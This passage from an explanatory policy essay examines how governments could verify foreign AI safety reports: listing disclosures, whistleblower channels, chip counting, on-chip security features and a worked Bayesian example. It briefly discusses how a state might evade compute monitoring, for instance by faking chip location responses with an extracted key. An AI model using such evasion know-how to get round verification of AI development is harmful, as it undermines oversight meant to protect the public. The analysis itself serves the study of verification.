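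The comparison also fails if the same government influences both filings. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it has to describe its risks to investors there. But China bans companies from disparaging its policies in listing documents, and the ban also applies to Hong Kong listings. An American official would learn more by comparing a Chinese developer's filings in Beijing and Brussels, if the European Commission agreed to share them.

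### Employees who can speak safely

An employee can reveal things that no outside test would find, such as a deleted log or a model the company never released. A tip is especially useful if it names a document that a regulator can demand, because the regulator then doesn't have to trust the employee's motives.

The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. If a company dismisses someone after a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. But the directive doesn't override rules on classified information. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who go to the attorney general or a federal authority, but not those who go to a foreign government.

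A government can reward foreign whistleblowers even where its laws don't protect them from retaliation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays tipsters, including foreigners, 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. But in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens in China who said the company had fired him for reporting suspected bribes. The court held that the American ban on retaliation didn't apply abroad. An engineer in Hangzhou could therefore collect a reward for exposing a listed AI company and still have no protection at home.

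*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, but suggests that their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew of a violation and how loyal those people were. A protected channel makes a disclosure that reports no problems more convincing only if employees know about the channel and believe it will protect them.

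### Chips, cables and inspectors

Even with outside tests, a foreign government still has to worry about models it has never seen, so researchers have proposed monitoring the computers that train AI. Baker and colleagues describe six ways, or "layers", to check whether a country is keeping an AI agreement. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and spying. The other three are security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

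A method can work even if the host state is dishonest, but still need that state's permission. For example, an inspector can count chips without trusting the official tally, but needs access to the building where they are kept.

| Method | What the host state must allow | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Spying and satellite images | Nothing | Yes, but results are uncertain |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing, though it may punish them | Yes |
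| Interviews with staff | Access to the staff | Yes, but people can lie |
| Counting chips in data centers | Entry and cameras | Yes |
| Data taps and power sensors | Installation and upkeep | No |
| Security features in chips | Trusted chips, perhaps new ones | No |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could start work immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to check that none were removed. The developer would then report what the chips had been used for, and the inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to see whether the results matched. The rerun needs a computing center that both sides trust not to leak the code, and nobody has built one.

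The aim of accounting for chip-hours is to show that too few are left over for a secret training run. If this worked, others could check a developer's statement that it had no larger unreleased model, much as inspectors check a nuclear plant's accounts by weighing its plutonium. Someone would still have to look for undeclared data centers. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding hidden buildings.

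Chips might also report their own location, for example by how quickly they respond to servers in known places. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the response. Both governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip sold in China. Nvidia denied the allegation.

A related technique could help outsiders test closed American models. The model would run in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so a Chinese tester could get the results without the weights. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

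Baker and colleagues likewise expect that a state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals also cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, so they would not cover an army unit that adapted a finished model for hacking, which would take far fewer chips. For now, a foreign government can get clues about secret work from the methods that need no permission, but it cannot use the more rigorous ones without an agreement that nobody has signed.

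### Too few people to check

Even if the CAC sent CAISI a complete and honest incident report, somebody in Washington would have to understand it, reproduce the problem and decide whom to warn. American agencies may not have enough people or agreed methods for this, so distrust, which people often blame for the thin exchange of safety information between Washington and Beijing, may not be the only obstacle. Axios reported in June that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk had slowed preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks.

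The Japanese test is good evidence for this view. Nobody hid anything from the institute. It had the weights, the test was public, and running all 41 tasks on GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679. But it still needed staff who noticed that a result of 3.8% was implausible and knew how to find out why. The British and American institutes trust each other, but their joint study of Kimi K3 was also limited.

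Institutions also change quickly. The American center opened as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and appears in recent NIST notices as CAISSI. China has no single equivalent. In 2025 it set up an association to represent it abroad on AI safety, but the association links existing universities and institutes, so an American official with a technical question may not know which of them to call.

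Lack of capacity is only part of the problem. The British institute gets to use American models without their full safeguards because the US government trusts the British government, and a Chinese institute could not get the same access by hiring more staff. More staff also wouldn't persuade the American or Chinese government to declassify a military accident. But capacity is easier to improve than trust. The American and Chinese institutes could run the same public test on the same open-weight model and explain any difference in their scores. Without exchanging secrets, each would learn whether the other could measure a hazard competently before having to rely on the other's warning.

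### One clean report and two outside tests

A foreign official is 70% confident that a Chinese open-weight model is safe. The developer reports that the model gives attackers no dangerous help, and the regulator accepts the report. If the enforcer is capable but the state suppresses three quarters of warnings, as in the earlier worked example, the report raises the official's confidence to only 73%.

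The official's own institute then downloads the model and tests it for the same hazard. In this illustration, the test detects the hazard 70% of the time when it exists and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't. A negative result is therefore three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and a positive result is seven times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one.

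| Outside test | No report from home | Clean report, heavy suppression | Clean report, no suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet done | 70% | 73% | 92% |
| Finds no hazard | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| Finds a hazard | 25% | 28% | 61% |

When the test agrees with the report, confidence rises to 89%, but almost all of the increase comes from the test, because confidence would have been 88% without the report. The official should also ask how good the test was. If a mistake like the one in the first Japanese run meant that the institute would find the hazard only 20% of the time, a clean result would raise confidence only from 73% to 76%.

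Under heavy suppression, a test that finds a hazard lowers the official's confidence to 28%. If the report had come from a capable enforcer whose state suppressed nothing, the same result would have left confidence at 61%, because the official would have had good reason to suspect a false alarm. In either case, a second institute should repeat the test with its own software. Under heavy suppression, a second hazard finding would lower confidence to about 5%, while a clean result would raise it to 54%.

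The conflict also affects how the official reads other reports from the same country. An official who began by thinking it equally likely that the state suppressed no warnings or three quarters of them would now put the chance of heavy suppression at 68%. A clean report on another Chinese developer would then raise confidence from 70% to 78%, instead of to 82% as it would have before the conflict.

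That conclusion holds only if the regulator looked for the hazard. The CAC's filing standard doesn't explicitly cover hacking, so its officials may have approved the model without learning what it could do. The foreign official should ask which tests the regulator ran before accusing it of hiding the result.
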